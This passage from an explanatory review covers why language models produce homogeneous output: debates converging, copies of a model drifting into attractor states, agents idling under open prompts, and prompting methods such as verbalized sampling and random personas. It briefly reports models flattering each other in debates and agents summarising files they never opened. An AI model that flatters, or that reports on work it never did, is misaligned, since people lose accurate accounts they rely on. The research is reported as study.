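Ko and Geiping had another model rate every message for traits such as flattery and comments about the conversation itself, to find out what the models were picking up from each other. Claude Haiku made far more of these comments than any other model, and its partners made more of them with Haiku than when talking to copies of themselves. In a debate about banning mobile phones, Haiku asked whether the speakers had really tested their consensus. Gemini Flash Lite praised this as "a critical metacognitive insight" and began analysing the discussion too. Haiku's partners also picked up its bold type and its habit of trying to end the conversation.

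Flattery spread from other models, mainly Gemini Flash Lite, Qwen and GPT-4o mini. One debate about school uniforms between Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini turned into an exchange of thanks and compliments with hardly any argument. Across all debates, agreement with the previous message, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last.

After each turn, the speakers gave their opinions by rating six statements about the topic from 1 to 5. Without assigned sides, each model settled at its own level of support, with Grok above the midpoint and Claude Haiku below it. In debates between different models with assigned sides, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move towards neutral from either side. Some GPT speakers who began as opponents became more supportive, while Grok remained strongly supportive throughout. Grok's messages could become similar to its partner's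 even when their opinions stayed apart.

The debate format limits how far these results apply. It gave the speakers a policy question and arguments to use, which may encourage both the initial disagreement and the later compromise. The debates also stopped at a fixed point, when the messages were on average still moving away from the original topic, so a longer debate might end differently. Conversations with no set topic could also bring out different habits.

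### Whether different models restore variety

When Ko and Geiping paired different models, the results looked more like a compromise between the models' habits than like conversations neither would have with its own copy. In 98% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, the endpoint moved part of the way towards the partner's. Endpoints also moved sideways, off the line between the two models, by an average of 0.82 times that line's length. Most of this sideways movement could be ordinary variation, because the distance was still 0.75 when the researchers substituted the model's endpoint from a same-model debate on another topic. But this comparison may understate the effect of pairing, since changing the topic adds differences that a second debate on the same topic wouldn't have.

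Groups of different models express more disagreement than copies of one model. When Qian told pairs of speakers to stress-test each other's arguments, those from different developers leaned towards disagreement in 43.7% of replies, compared with 12.0% for copies of one model. Their final answers still rarely differed from their first. Speakers don't seem to favour partners that share their model. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), neutral speakers were no closer to the partisan running on the same model than to the other partisan. When Kong and colleagues combined three models in long conversations, separate runs became more alike.

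The clearest gain comes from *Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026), which tested a system for comparing policies. Three debaters each argued for one option. Seven evaluators, each assigned a value such as security or simplicity, then read the debate and ranked the options. In one version, every debater and evaluator was a copy of Mistral-7B. In the other, each evaluator was a different small model, and the three debaters also differed.

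When the speakers were different models instead of copies of one model, the leading housing policy's average number of first-choice votes fell from about 4.5 to 3.4 out of seven. The results also varied more between runs. With copies of one model, public housing won 23 of 25 runs. With different models, rent control won 15 of 35, public housing 12 and deregulation 3, with five ties. If a tie counts as a separate outcome, the effective number of outcomes rose from 1.4 to 3.4.

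On child welfare, using several models instead of one lowered the leading option's average votes from about 5.6 to 4.5, but the same option still won 32 of 35 runs, compared with all 25 runs with one model. It offered families more support than the alternatives, and most of the models preferred it. Using different models adds little variety to the outcome when their default opinions are the same.

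The gain may not come from mixing models alone, because Sela compared the mixed group with copies of only one model and chose each evaluator's model partly for how well it expressed the assigned value. The evaluators voted without seeing one another's rankings or reasons. In an earlier version, they read summaries of the others' critiques and could reconsider. Many then switched to an option that nobody had criticised, and consensus increased.

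## Free-chat and self-directed prompts

A debate about school uniforms stays fairly close to school uniforms, whoever takes part, so conversations might vary more if models aren't given a subject. A free-chat prompt leaves the subject open with an opening such as "talk about anything". A self-directed prompt also tells the model to choose its own subject, goal or plan and then pursue it, as in "Pick an unusual subject, write a plan in five parts, and work through it."

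A free-chat prompt doesn't set a subject, so separate runs can differ from the first message onward. But if the prompt favours no subject, the choice depends on the model's existing probabilities, which training may have narrowed.

A self-directed prompt could also limit how much a conversation narrows as it goes on. In the earlier worked example, feedback between turns gave a conversation a 64% chance of spending all five turns on the model's own experience and none on gardening. That chance would fall to 33% if the model drew each turn's subject independently beforehand and kept to the plan, and to zero if the plan also had to include both subjects.

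However, the model also writes the plan. If it writes nearly the same plan every time, each conversation will cover several subjects, but all the conversations will cover the same ones.

### Five ways of saying "talk about anything"

A small experiment from February 2026, which produced the loop about climbing grades, tested free chat on a wide range of models. The experimenter connected two copies of each model, gave them a system prompt describing them as helpful assistants, and let them talk for 30 turns. The five opening prompts included "You have complete freedom to discuss whatever you want" and "No constraints. What would you like to explore?"

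Most models' conversations ended in roughly the same way whichever of the five openings they started from, but the endings differed between models. GPT-5.2 tended to build systems. In one run, its two copies kept revising a "Growth Contract" for somebody's career. Neither copy had a job, but each asked the other for details of its job until one made up an engineering role so that they could continue. Another model's conversations moved from a big question to a governance framework, which the copies then kept amending. A third model began by discussing what it is like to be an AI, then used more and more metaphors. Goodbyes took up 30% to 50% of its turns and shrank from paragraphs to punctuation marks.

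These habits resemble the separate endpoints that Ko and Geiping found in debates, but here no topic or assigned side could have produced them. One weakness is the small number of runs. Another is that the five openings mean much the same thing, so the experiment can't show how a model responds to a very different invitation.

The format may also have encouraged some of the loops. Each copy received the other's messages as if they came from a user, but neither had a request to make, so a polite offer of help could only lead to another.

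### How the endings changed during training

One theory is that a long, aimless conversation takes a model so far from its training examples that it reverts to behaviors of its base model, such as repeating itself. To explore this, the experimenter ran the same test on versions of OLMo saved at different points in post-training.

Early in supervised fine-tuning, the copies repeated offers of help followed by a growing chain of postscripts. At step 6,000 of the same stage, the copies in all five runs kept sending each other the same messages word for word. After preference training with DPO, one line of models produced a programming tutorial, a fantasy story whose plot advanced, and ideas for a festival. The early reinforcement-learning versions discussed gene editing and the glow of the vampire squid. By step 2,300, four of the five runs ended in sparse lines about silence and presence.

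The theory fits the early repetition, since base models are prone to loops, but it fits the meditative endings less well because they became common late in training, when the model had moved furthest from its base version.

The DPO result also seems to conflict with Karouzos and colleagues' finding that DPO made the single answers of OLMo's Instruct models less varied. Both results can be true if DPO narrows the range of first answers but makes the model more likely to start on something specific, which prevents a loop of empty offers. With five runs per version, some of these differences could be due to chance.

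### Banning the habit, setting a topic and simulating a user

The experimenter next tried to suppress GPT-5.2's usual behaviour with a new system prompt. It contained nine prohibitions, including bans on frameworks, numbered versions, code and decision trees, and told the model to talk like a person. The conversation began with the feeling of being busy but dissatisfied. By turn 22, one copy was offering the other a ten-minute task based on two words picked from a menu. The banned habit had returned in the form of self-help advice, and the conversation ended with a set of rules for writing a first draft.

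Three runs that added climbing as a topic to the prohibitions stayed on climbing to the end and avoided the earlier loop. But the three conversations were similar. The model kept its analytical habit, and each conversation turned into a detailed diagnosis of how one slipping foot leads to the next problem.

In another variation, one copy played a human user. Two copies of Grok started with spreadsheets and went on to fantasy football, a difficult video-game boss, beer recipes and music playlists. The conversation was more down-to-earth than Grok's usual half-mystical jargon, although the messages still escalated into capital letters and strings of emoji. With Claude, the simulated user mostly found new ways to leave, such as closing the laptop, and the two copies kept exchanging hearts. Assigning a role can therefore bring up subjects that an open invitation doesn't, but these were single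 examples, and nobody measured how much repeated runs differed.

### From "spiritual bliss" to circular goodbyes

Anthropic did many more runs for the 2025 system card of Claude Opus 4. It had two copies of the model talk to each other, with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, they quickly turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then moved to gratitude and, in most cases, to themes of cosmic unity by turn 30. Many conversations ended in Sanskrit phrases, emoji or blank messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not trained the model to behave this way.

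The vocabulary was very similar across 200 conversations. "Consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in 99.5% of them. The share of conversations with a feature is better evidence of similarity across runs than the average count, because a single conversation can inflate the average. The spiral emoji appeared 15 times per transcript on average, but one conversation contained 2,725 of them, about 91% of the total, and only 16.5% of the transcripts used it at all.

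In Asterisk, Anthropic's Kyle Fish recalls that nearly all of these conversations moved from consciousness to gratitude to something like bliss, though they differed in flavour and in exactly where they ended. Comparing only the last messages would therefore have missed some of the similarity.

In the Opus 4 card, when copies of the model could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before the spiritual stage. They had still discussed consciousness and thanked each other profusely. Requiring the copies to keep talking therefore seems to have contributed to the spiritual ending but not to the choice of subject.

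The same state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests in which the model had a specific task or role. One of these conversations began with plans for a criminal network and ended with lines about a gateless gate. Having a task seems to have made the state much less common.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview applied a similar test to several generations of models, and the typical content differed considerably between them. Claude Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself (50% of runs), while Claude Opus 4.6 most often discussed how far the exchange was a performance (46%). The blissful ending appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 instead ended by trading single emoji in 66% and 57% of runs, respectively.

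The newer models' conversations may not have been much more varied. Two randomly chosen Claude Sonnet 4 conversations would both be mainly about consciousness about 52% of the time (0.72²), and two from Mythos Preview would both be mainly about uncertainty 25% of the time (0.50²). These figures are minimums for how often two conversations share a main subject, because two conversations could also match on a less common one.

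The difference also depends on the labels. Mythos Preview's uncertainty was mainly about its own experience, and a broader label could group that with consciousness. Up to about 55% of its conversations could fall under the combined label, much closer to Sonnet 4's 72%.

In the test with repeated "hi" messages, no two plots matched, so minimal input can also produce a lot of variety. Fiction offers many details that fit equally well, so small random choices can lead to very different plots. But the details were not completely independent. Among the handful of published examples, a prime number is named "Doug" in one story and a duck has the same name in another.

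Earlier models' reactions to repeated greetings ranged from fun facts about each number to musical parodies. Anthropic describes the tests as one-offs, so they can't show whether each model would react the same way again.

It is unclear whether newer Claude models have the same defaults. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists no section on open-ended self-interaction in its contents, and neither does the September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The September card reports that Mythos 5.1's most frequent concern was whether its reports about itself are valid. This resembles Mythos Preview's favourite subject, but the finding comes from model welfare tests, so it doesn't show what two copies of the model would choose to discuss with each other.

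### How a small bias could grow

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares these conversations to a chain of AI-generated images, in which a program keeps redrawing its last picture and usually ends with a grotesque caricature. A bias too small to notice in one step can become obvious after many. On this account, a slight bias towards warm or spiritual language would grow as two copies of Claude responded to each other.

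A simple model shows when this would happen. Let xₜ be how spiritual message t is, on some scale that starts at zero, and let

xₜ₊₁ = a × xₜ + b

Here a is how much of the last message's tone carries over to the next, and b is the small push the model adds each time. Suppose b is 0.1. If half the tone carries over (a = 0.5), the tone levels off at 0.2. If 90% carries over, it levels off at 1. If everything carries over, it keeps rising and reaches 3 after 30 messages.

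The same bias can therefore be barely visible or dominate the conversation, depending on how closely each message follows the last. In the version where everything carries over, the tone reaches only 0.7 after seven messages, which would fit the finding that Opus 4's shorter conversations usually ended before the spiritual stage. A task might reduce the carry-over by bringing each reply back to the work, which would help explain why the state was less common in task-based tests.

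Amplification explains the opening subject less well, because Opus 4's copies turned to consciousness almost immediately in nearly every run, before repetition could build up a small bias. This looks like a strong preference at the start, followed by a gradual change of tone.

The situation might suggest the subject. Many of the opening messages remark on meeting another AI, and a model continuing such a scene might turn to machine consciousness because people often write about the two together. The simulated-user test offers some support, since Grok's copies discussed football and beer when one of them played a person. But the situation can't be the whole explanation, because later Claude models received similar invitations and chose other subjects.

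Post-training is another likely cause, since it shapes a model's warmth, curiosity and politeness. Training for a general character can have side effects, so it may have led to the blissful state even though Anthropic says it didn't intend this. Politeness might also explain the repeated goodbyes. If both copies answer every farewell and neither can end the exchange, they will continue until the software stops them.

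### What the choice of subject says about a model

The subject a model turns to in free conversation may not show what it prefers in general. In another test in the Opus 4 card, Anthropic repeatedly offered the model two tasks and told it to complete the one it preferred. Opus 4 strongly avoided harmful tasks and tended to favour easier ones and those that left the choice open, but it showed no consistent preference for any topic or type of task. Yet in free conversation it nearly always chose consciousness. That choice seems to depend on the open invitation and the AI partner, not just on a general preference for the subject.

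The task test used broad topic categories, such as science and the humanities, which could have hidden narrower preferences. One of Opus 4's highest-rated tasks was to design an art installation that conveys how a non-human animal senses the world. Mythos Preview also chose to develop an immersive artwork about non-human senses, citing Thomas Nagel's essay on what it is like to be a bat. It brought up the cultural theorist Mark Fisher in several unrelated philosophical conversations. These examples suggest that a model can return to particular ideas even when its choice of broad topics looks balanced, although Anthropic selected the Fisher example because it stood out.

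### Agents with nothing they have to do

An agent is a model that can take actions, such as reading and writing files, as well as produce text. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) tested whether open invitations reliably lead agents to choose varied goals. The study used ten models and four invented workplaces: a city budget round, hospital staffing, a college course catalogue and the monitoring of waterways. Each workplace had a folder with plenty of problems the agent could choose to work on, such as overdue reviews and gaps in the data.

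Three of the prompts left the task open: "Do what you want", "Explore the environment and decide what to do" and "You have no assigned task". A fourth was a request for a short summary of the files. Each agent could take up to 50 actions, and the researchers collected 15 runs for every combination of model, prompt and workplace, 2,400 in all.

With the open prompts, agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a file or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. With the explicit summary task, they produced something in 86% of runs but read the records in only half, so many summarised files they had not opened. Across all four prompts, 84% of actions were exploration, and about a third of that was rereading files.

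In 32% of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction. It had no way to ask for one, so these runs counted as inaction unless the agent did something else. The folders never changed, whereas messages or deadlines in a real workplace might have prompted more activity. Several of the models were small or fairly old, and newer agents might do better.

The model mattered more than the prompt or the workplace. The share of runs that produced something ranged from 0% for Google's Gemma-3-12B to 90% for Apertus-8B, a fully open model, though much of what Apertus wrote was generic filler. Across the four workplaces, the share ranged only from 17.6% to 20.4%. In one pair of runs with the same prompt and files, Claude Sonnet 4 read each file once and stopped at turn 9, while Mistral's model was still rereading the introductory file at turn 50.

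The researchers also compared these runs with 1,000 earlier ones in a nearly empty folder. The overall production rates were similar, at 16.0% and 18.7% respectively, and the models ranked in much the same order. Giving an agent more material to work with was not enough to make it choose a project.

### How much the wording mattered

Kozachek and Srivastava checked whether these results depended on the exact wording of the prompts. They gave two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, four rewordings each, two that gave the model freedom and two that said it had no task. They ran 80 tests in the nearly empty folder and 320 in the four workplaces.

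In the workplaces, the kind of output stayed the same however the freedom prompt was worded. Llama's files were generic filler whenever they had any content to assess, and the files Qwen wrote matched the records. But the amount of activity changed a great deal. In the education workplace, 60% of Qwen's runs stated a need for instructions with the original prompt, 0% with one rewording and 100% with the other.

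With only ten runs per combination, some of this variation is chance, but pooling the four workplaces shows that the wording strongly affected how often Llama acted. It produced something in 42.5% of runs after "No task has been assigned to you" and in 80% after "There is currently no task for you to complete", although the two sentences mean almost the same thing. With 40 runs for each wording, the difference of 37.5 percentage points is nearly four times its standard error.

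This complicates using many rewordings to get variety, because rewording an open invitation might change how active a model is without changing the kind of content it produces. The test can't show whether larger models behave this way. It also sorted outputs into broad types, so it could have missed differences in subject within each type.

None of the three open prompts strictly required the agent to commit to a goal. "Explore the environment and decide what to do" came closest, but an agent could explore for 50 turns without deciding anything. A prompt that requires a written goal before the first action would test self-direction more directly.

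### Models that write their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models a more definite form of self-direction by letting them rewrite their own system prompts. Each model began with an empty prompt, drafted a new version, tried it out in conversations, and then either adopted the change or declared that it had finished. It could repeat this process up to 20 times.

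One set of instructions gave the model no goal, another asked it to make itself happier, and a third asked it to make itself better and let it define "better". Each model had three runs with each set of instructions, for a total of 54 runs.

The results again depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared that they had finished in all 18 of their runs, usually after a few versions. GPT-4o did so in one of nine. The instructions also mattered, with models stopping by themselves in 15 of 18 runs with no goal, 9 of 18 with the goal of happiness, and 7 of 18 with the goal of improvement. Without a goal, most models wrote a description of a helpful assistant and then stopped.

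Stroganov extended one improvement run to 101 versions to see whether GPT-4o would eventually stop revising the prompt, and it did not. About 30% of the distinct words in a typical new version were absent from the previous one. Stroganov then sampled 20 of the revisions and had the model compare answers written with the old and new prompts. In all 20 cases, the model showed no consistent preference, because its choice changed when the order of the answers did. The revisions varied the wording without any improvement the model could detect, though answers of equal quality could still have differed in content.

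In one happiness run, Gemini 3 Pro changed characters as well as wording. It became the Weaver, the Gardener, the Resonance and the Prism, among others, and each new character criticised the last. The Gardener, for example, objected that a tapestry is dead because it doesn't grow. The same characters came back every four or five versions, so the distance between neighbouring versions would make the run look constantly new even though it was repeating.

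The final prompts also had much in common across models. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared as a value in most runs of every model. To compare runs, Stroganov divided the number of values that two final prompts shared by the number that appeared in either. The average was 0.59 for prompts by the same model and 0.48 for prompts by different models. Each model therefore had recognisable habits, but its prompts were only modestly more similar to each other than to those of other models.

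### A goal can move content without widening it

In Stroganov's experiment, another model labelled the tone of every final prompt, which allows a rough comparison between having no goal and having a specific one. With no goal, seven of the 18 prompts were labelled pragmatic, five aspirational and six something else. With the happiness goal, 14 were labelled philosophical and four aspirational.

With "other" counted as one category, the effective number of tones was about 3.0 with no goal and 1.7 with the happiness goal. Most of the prompts written with the happiness goal shared a style that was uncommon without it. Someone who wants unusual content might therefore prefer the happiness goal, while someone who wants separate runs to differ might prefer to give no goal.

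The improvement goal did not narrow the tone in this way. Six of its prompts were pragmatic, six aspirational, five didactic and one other, which gives an effective number of about 3.5 tones. An instruction to improve is more open to interpretation than one to be happy, so the effect of a goal seems to depend on how strongly it suggests a particular kind of answer. These counts are based on only 18 prompts per instruction, the labels are approximate, and a system prompt is a much narrower kind of text than a conversation.

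### Plans written before the dialogue

Developers who generate training data have used a more structured kind of self-direction. In *Self-Directed Synthetic Dialogues*, a dataset from 2024, a model first wrote a plan for a conversation and then followed it in a conversation with itself. The models included Llama 2 70B, DBRX and Mistral Large, all much less capable than current models. The method is relevant here because it separates choosing the content from holding the conversation.

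A written plan has an advantage over the vague intentions that models form in free chat, such as the joint tasks that copies of Claude soon dropped. If the plan stays in the system prompt, both speakers see it at every turn, and it can specify when to change the subject. The climbing runs suggest that a plan kept there can guide a conversation for 30 turns, at least when it consists of a single topic.

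Repeated plans could still be the weak point, and measuring only the movement within each transcript would hide them.

None of the free-chat or agent experiments compares free chat, a model-written plan and a plan with subjects drawn from outside the model, using the same model and number of turns. A fair test would do so, and would measure the plans separately from the conversations. If the plans were alike, the problem would lie in the model's choices. If they differed but the conversations still ended alike, the model would be drifting from the plan as it talked.

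### When freedom widens a conversation

An open invitation should increase across-run diversity compared with a single set topic, because even a model with a strong default sometimes picks another subject. The gain may be small, though. If half of a model's free conversations are about one subject and the rest are divided equally among five others, the effective number of subjects is about 4.5. Assigning one of the same six subjects at random before each run would give 6.

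Giving a model freedom is most likely to produce variety when the model has no dominant default, or when the form offers many equally good possibilities, as it did in the stories about repeated greetings. It is least likely to do so in a long conversation between copies of one model that have no task and no way to stop. Kong and colleagues' speakers had an infinite space and no rules, and their conversations still stayed close to where they began.

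That result is useful for studying a model's habits, because an open prompt reveals tendencies that a task would partly hide. Someone who wants varied content has to supply some of the variety by giving the model a different role, subject or plan in each run.

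## Prompts that ask for variety

A prompt can ask for variety directly by requesting several answers at once, ruling out the obvious one, or including something that changes from run to run, such as a character to play. Researchers have mostly tested these prompts on single replies, such as jokes, metaphors and short stories. A prompt that works for one reply may not work for a conversation of thirty turns, because an unusual opening can still lead to the usual ending.

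### Several answers with probabilities

When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for a joke about coffee, all three gave the same one. The researchers' remedy, verbalized sampling, replaces that request with one such as "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". The user or a script then picks one joke from the list at random, either with equal chances or in proportion to the stated probabilities.

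A model asked for one joke will most likely give the most typical one, but if asked for five, it will most likely give a typical list, which contains different jokes. The researchers argue that asking for probabilities helps further, because a model that has to describe a whole distribution should fall back on the one it learned in pretraining, before typicality bias narrowed it.

*Verbalized Sampling* tests the basic method and two variants. In one, the model reasons step by step before it writes the list. In the other, the user asks for more lists in the same conversation. The researchers collected 30 texts for each prompt, five per list. The table shows the texts' semantic diversity as a percentage, averaged across models.

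| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, asked afresh each time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Plain list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| List with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| List with probabilities, after reasoning | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |
| Several such lists in one conversation | 23.2 | 36.0 | 62.8 |

The plain list accounts for 59% of the basic method's gain for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes. Human raters saw a clearer benefit from the probabilities in stories. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of stories averaged 2.74 with single requests, 2.76 with plain lists and 3.06 with verbalized sampling. For jokes, the averages were 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01.

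Later comparisons were less favourable to verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that it did about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or worse. When GPT-4o gave up to 50 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 90% of the possible answers and verbalized sampling covered 84%. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (*Gacha Decoding*, 2026) also found that plain lists often produced more variety, in tests that included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They suggest their results differ from the original ones because they tuned the length of the lists and collected up to 512 replies per prompt, far more than earlier studies.

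Drawing answers from lists adds only limited variety across repeated runs if the lists themselves are alike. In the verbalized sampling paper, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked to name a US state 100 times and said California 95 times. With verbalized sampling, it gave five lists of 20 answers, which included California only five times and covered 20 states in total. If no list repeated a state, all five lists must have contained the same 20. Someone who drew one state from each new list would then get a good mixture of those 20 but never see the other 30.

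### Whether the stated probabilities mean anything

In one published example, the model gave its five coffee jokes probabilities of 0.18, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.07. These add up to 0.62, so a script has to rescale them before drawing a joke. The rescaled probabilities give an effective number of 4.8 jokes, compared with 5 for an equal draw, so for this list the probabilities hardly affect how varied the results would be.

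Evidence suggests that the probabilities a model states don't match how often it would give each answer if asked directly. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared the two for the destinations of travellers flying from Indianapolis. When Llama-3.3-70B named one destination at a time, it chose very few airports most of the time, but its stated distribution was spread over many. This difference is the reason for using verbalized sampling, since the typical joke would get a probability near 1 if the stated probabilities matched the model's direct answers.

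The probabilities might instead describe how common an answer is in the world or in the training text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, the stated probabilities for US states were fairly close to how often the states appeared in a large collection of web pages. The KL divergence between the two was 0.14 for GPT-4.1 and 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4, where 0 is a perfect match. A plain list scored 0.44, but it named every state once, so it could not show that some are mentioned more than others. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also supports this reading. Most of the general-purpose models it tested described the spread of people's answers more accurately than they reproduced it when sampled repeatedly.

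Accuracy also varies between models. In tests where models worked together, *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini's repeated answers were a better guide to its uncertainty than its stated probabilities, while GPT-5.4-nano's stated probabilities were better calibrated than its repeated answers.

It is still unclear what a probability means for a story. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that the check in *Verbalized Sampling* used closed sets of answers, such as states, countries and programming languages. One model assigned a probability of 0.12 to a story about a bespectacled bear who teaches berry identification. The chance of producing that exact text is practically zero, so the number could only refer to a kind of story, and nobody has counted the kinds.

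A probability threshold can still be useful as an instruction. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for answers with probabilities below a threshold, diversity rose as they lowered the threshold from 1 to 0.001. The model may simply have treated a low threshold as a request for unusual answers.

### A simulated donor

The best evidence about whole conversations comes from a test on PersuasionForGood, a collection of dialogues in which one person tries to persuade another to donate part of a small payment to the charity Save the Children. Nine models played the person being persuaded, each time with the profile of a real participant, and GPT-4.1 played the persuader. At every turn, the model wrote several candidate replies with a probability for each, and the software drew one to continue the conversation.

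The researchers compared the simulated donations with those of 200 real participants. They measured the gap as the largest difference, at any donation amount, between the shares of simulated and real people who gave that much or less. They also measured how much the persuadee's messages varied within each dialogue.

| Persuadee | Gap in donations | Distinct-1 | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
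| One reply per turn | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Plain list, one reply drawn | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Verbalized sampling, equal draw | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Verbalized sampling, weighted draw | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Small model fine-tuned on the human dialogues | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| People | – | 0.42 | 0.72 |

When responses were drawn with equal probability, verbalized sampling reduced the gap by half in donations and by about 60% in semantic diversity, but by only 38% in distinct-1. The simulated people also still used more complicated language than real ones. DeepSeek-R1 improved most, and its gap in donations, 0.11, was slightly smaller than the fine-tuned model's. In one dialogue, a simulated donor offered ten cents, then decided to keep the full two dollars because money for groceries was tight.

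The simulated donations became more realistic as a group but hardly more accurate for each person. The average difference between a simulated donation and the matching participant's real one fell only from 0.65 to 0.63. The method seems to have added refusals and small gifts in about the right numbers without assigning them to the right people. That may be good enough for studying how a crowd would react, but not for predicting what one person would do.

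The equal draw also matched the donations better than the draw weighted by probability. The versions also differed in the number of candidates, which the model chose in one version and which was always five in the other. Even so, the result does not suggest that the probabilities helped in choosing a reply.

The test shows more diversity within conversations and a more realistic spread of outcomes across characters, but it doesn't measure diversity across runs, which would require simulating the same character many times with the same persuader. The setting also helped keep the conversation on course, because the persuader had a fixed aim and wasn't told to vary its replies. Two copies of a model in free chat would have no fixed aim to keep them on course.

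### Rewording the request

A user can also ask for one answer but word the request differently. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on their 12 metaphor topics and 15 models, with 50 answers per model for each topic and wording. The plain request was "Write a metaphor about time", with the topic changed as needed. The five alternatives asked for:

- a creative metaphor;
- an original, memorable metaphor without clichés;
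- a metaphor inspired by an unexpected domain;
- a metaphor from a poet "known for startling, unexpected imagery that avoids clichés";
- a different approach from the one most language models would take.

All five prompts raised both the average diversity of a single model's answers and the diversity of the pooled answers on every embedding measure. The poet persona had the largest effect, raising the effective rank of the pooled answers from 43.7 to 120.2. Someone using only one model would gain less. The average effective rank of a single model's answers rose from 17.4 to 28.9, an increase of two-thirds.

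To find out whether the alternative prompts produced more ideas, the researchers had Claude Fable 5 label the core idea of 100 answers for each topic, under the plain request and two of the alternatives. With the poet persona, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 0.48 to 0.34, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. Asking for a different approach had almost the same effect.

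These three results are compatible, because a change of wording can raise the effective rank without adding ideas. For example, metaphors that describe time as a frozen river, a river of rust or a river that runs uphill differ in wording, but they all share the idea of time as a river.

The most common idea's share can also fall because other existing ideas become more common. Suppose four ideas have shares of 48%, 26%, 16% and 10%, which gives an effective number of 3.4. If the shares change to 34%, 26%, 22% and 18%, the effective number rises to 3.9 with no new idea. Someone who uses the prompt repeatedly would see the most common idea less often, but would still see only the same four ideas.

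The labelling could also have missed new ideas, because it counted an idea only if at least ten of the 100 answers shared it. The share of answers that fitted none of the counted ideas rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. If each of those answers expressed a different idea, the effective number would have risen from roughly 8 to roughly 20. If they were muddled versions of familiar ideas, the real gain would be close to the small one reported. Someone would have to read the unclassified answers to tell which is closer to the truth.

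Length doesn't explain the effect, since the poet's answers were about a quarter shorter than the plain ones. But the prompt combined a persona with a request to avoid clichés, so the test can't separate their effects. The researchers also didn't measure the quality of the answers. They cite an earlier benchmark in which a system prompt that asked for novelty barely changed the number of distinct answers.

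A fixed rewording gives every run the same new instruction, so it may replace one common answer with another. The poet's most common idea still made up a third of the classifiable answers.

### Asking for something unlike the last answer

Another approach is to keep asking. The user asks for a joke about coffee, then writes "Tell another joke about coffee", and so on. The earlier answers stay in the context, so the model can avoid them.

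This works better for some tasks than for others. In *Verbalized Sampling*, it nearly doubled the diversity of jokes, from 30.0% to 57.6%, but raised the diversity of poems only from 11.4% to 14.9%. The researchers also collected 100 answers to each of 40 questions with many short answers, such as the names of US states. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 covered 5% of the valid answers when each request started a new conversation, 20% when it was asked for another answer in the same conversation, and 60% when it was asked for lists of 20. It therefore repeated itself heavily even when its earlier answers were in view. DeepSeek-R1 covered 68% whether it was asked for another answer each time or for lists.

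Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, tested a more demanding version. They took 44 story prompts from Reddit, each with several stories by people, and had ten models write stories from the same prompts. To compare plots, they asked which of two stories had a narrative more similar to a reference story's. With ordinary requests, when the reference came from a model and the choice was between a person's story and another model's, human raters picked the other model's story 91% of the time.

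In the sequential test, the models took turns, and each was given all the earlier stories for that prompt, including those by other models in its group, and told to make its own as different as possible. Each model's stories became somewhat less alike. But in all three groups (leading commercial models, mid-sized open models and versions of OLMo), stories by models still resembled one another far more than they resembled human ones.

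Thennal and Hatzel conclude that the stories remained homogeneous, but their measure only ranks similarity. The judge was a small model trained for the purpose, and it agreed with human raters 77% of the time. If all the model-written stories moved further apart but the human stories remained further away still, the judge would make the same choices as before, and the heatmap of results would show no improvement. The test therefore shows that the instruction didn't close the gap with human writers, but it is weaker evidence of how much variety the instruction added.

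Even when told to avoid the earlier stories in its context, a model may copy from them, as it does from other text there. It could satisfy the instruction by changing the names and the setting while keeping the basic plot.

Sequential requests also do little to make separate runs differ. If two conversations begin with the same joke, asking for another tends to produce the same second joke in both. In Kong and colleagues' long simulations, the instruction to avoid earlier topics had the same weakness.

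### Personas, languages and random strings

Separate runs are more likely to differ if the prompt includes something chosen at random outside the model. With random personas, software picks a character from a large prepared set and adds it to the prompt, for example, "Answer as a retired bus driver who keeps bees." Unlike the poet, who was the same in every run, the character changes each time, which brings in different subjects and opinions.

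A simpler method is to put a different random string, such as "aYn67", in the prompt for each run, with an instruction to let it shape the answer. This changes the context without favouring one idea over another. However, the model still has to turn the string into a choice, and it can do so superficially or in the same way each time.

Geng and colleagues compared both methods with lists and with their own technique, Gacha Decoding, in which the model proposes options and software makes the choices:

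1. The model names the decisions that will shape the reply, such as a story's setting and main character.
2. It lists distinct options for the first decision, and a random number generator picks one.
3. It lists options for the next decision that fit the choice already made, and the generator picks again.
4. After the last decision, the model proposes several complete plans, the generator picks one, and the model writes the reply.

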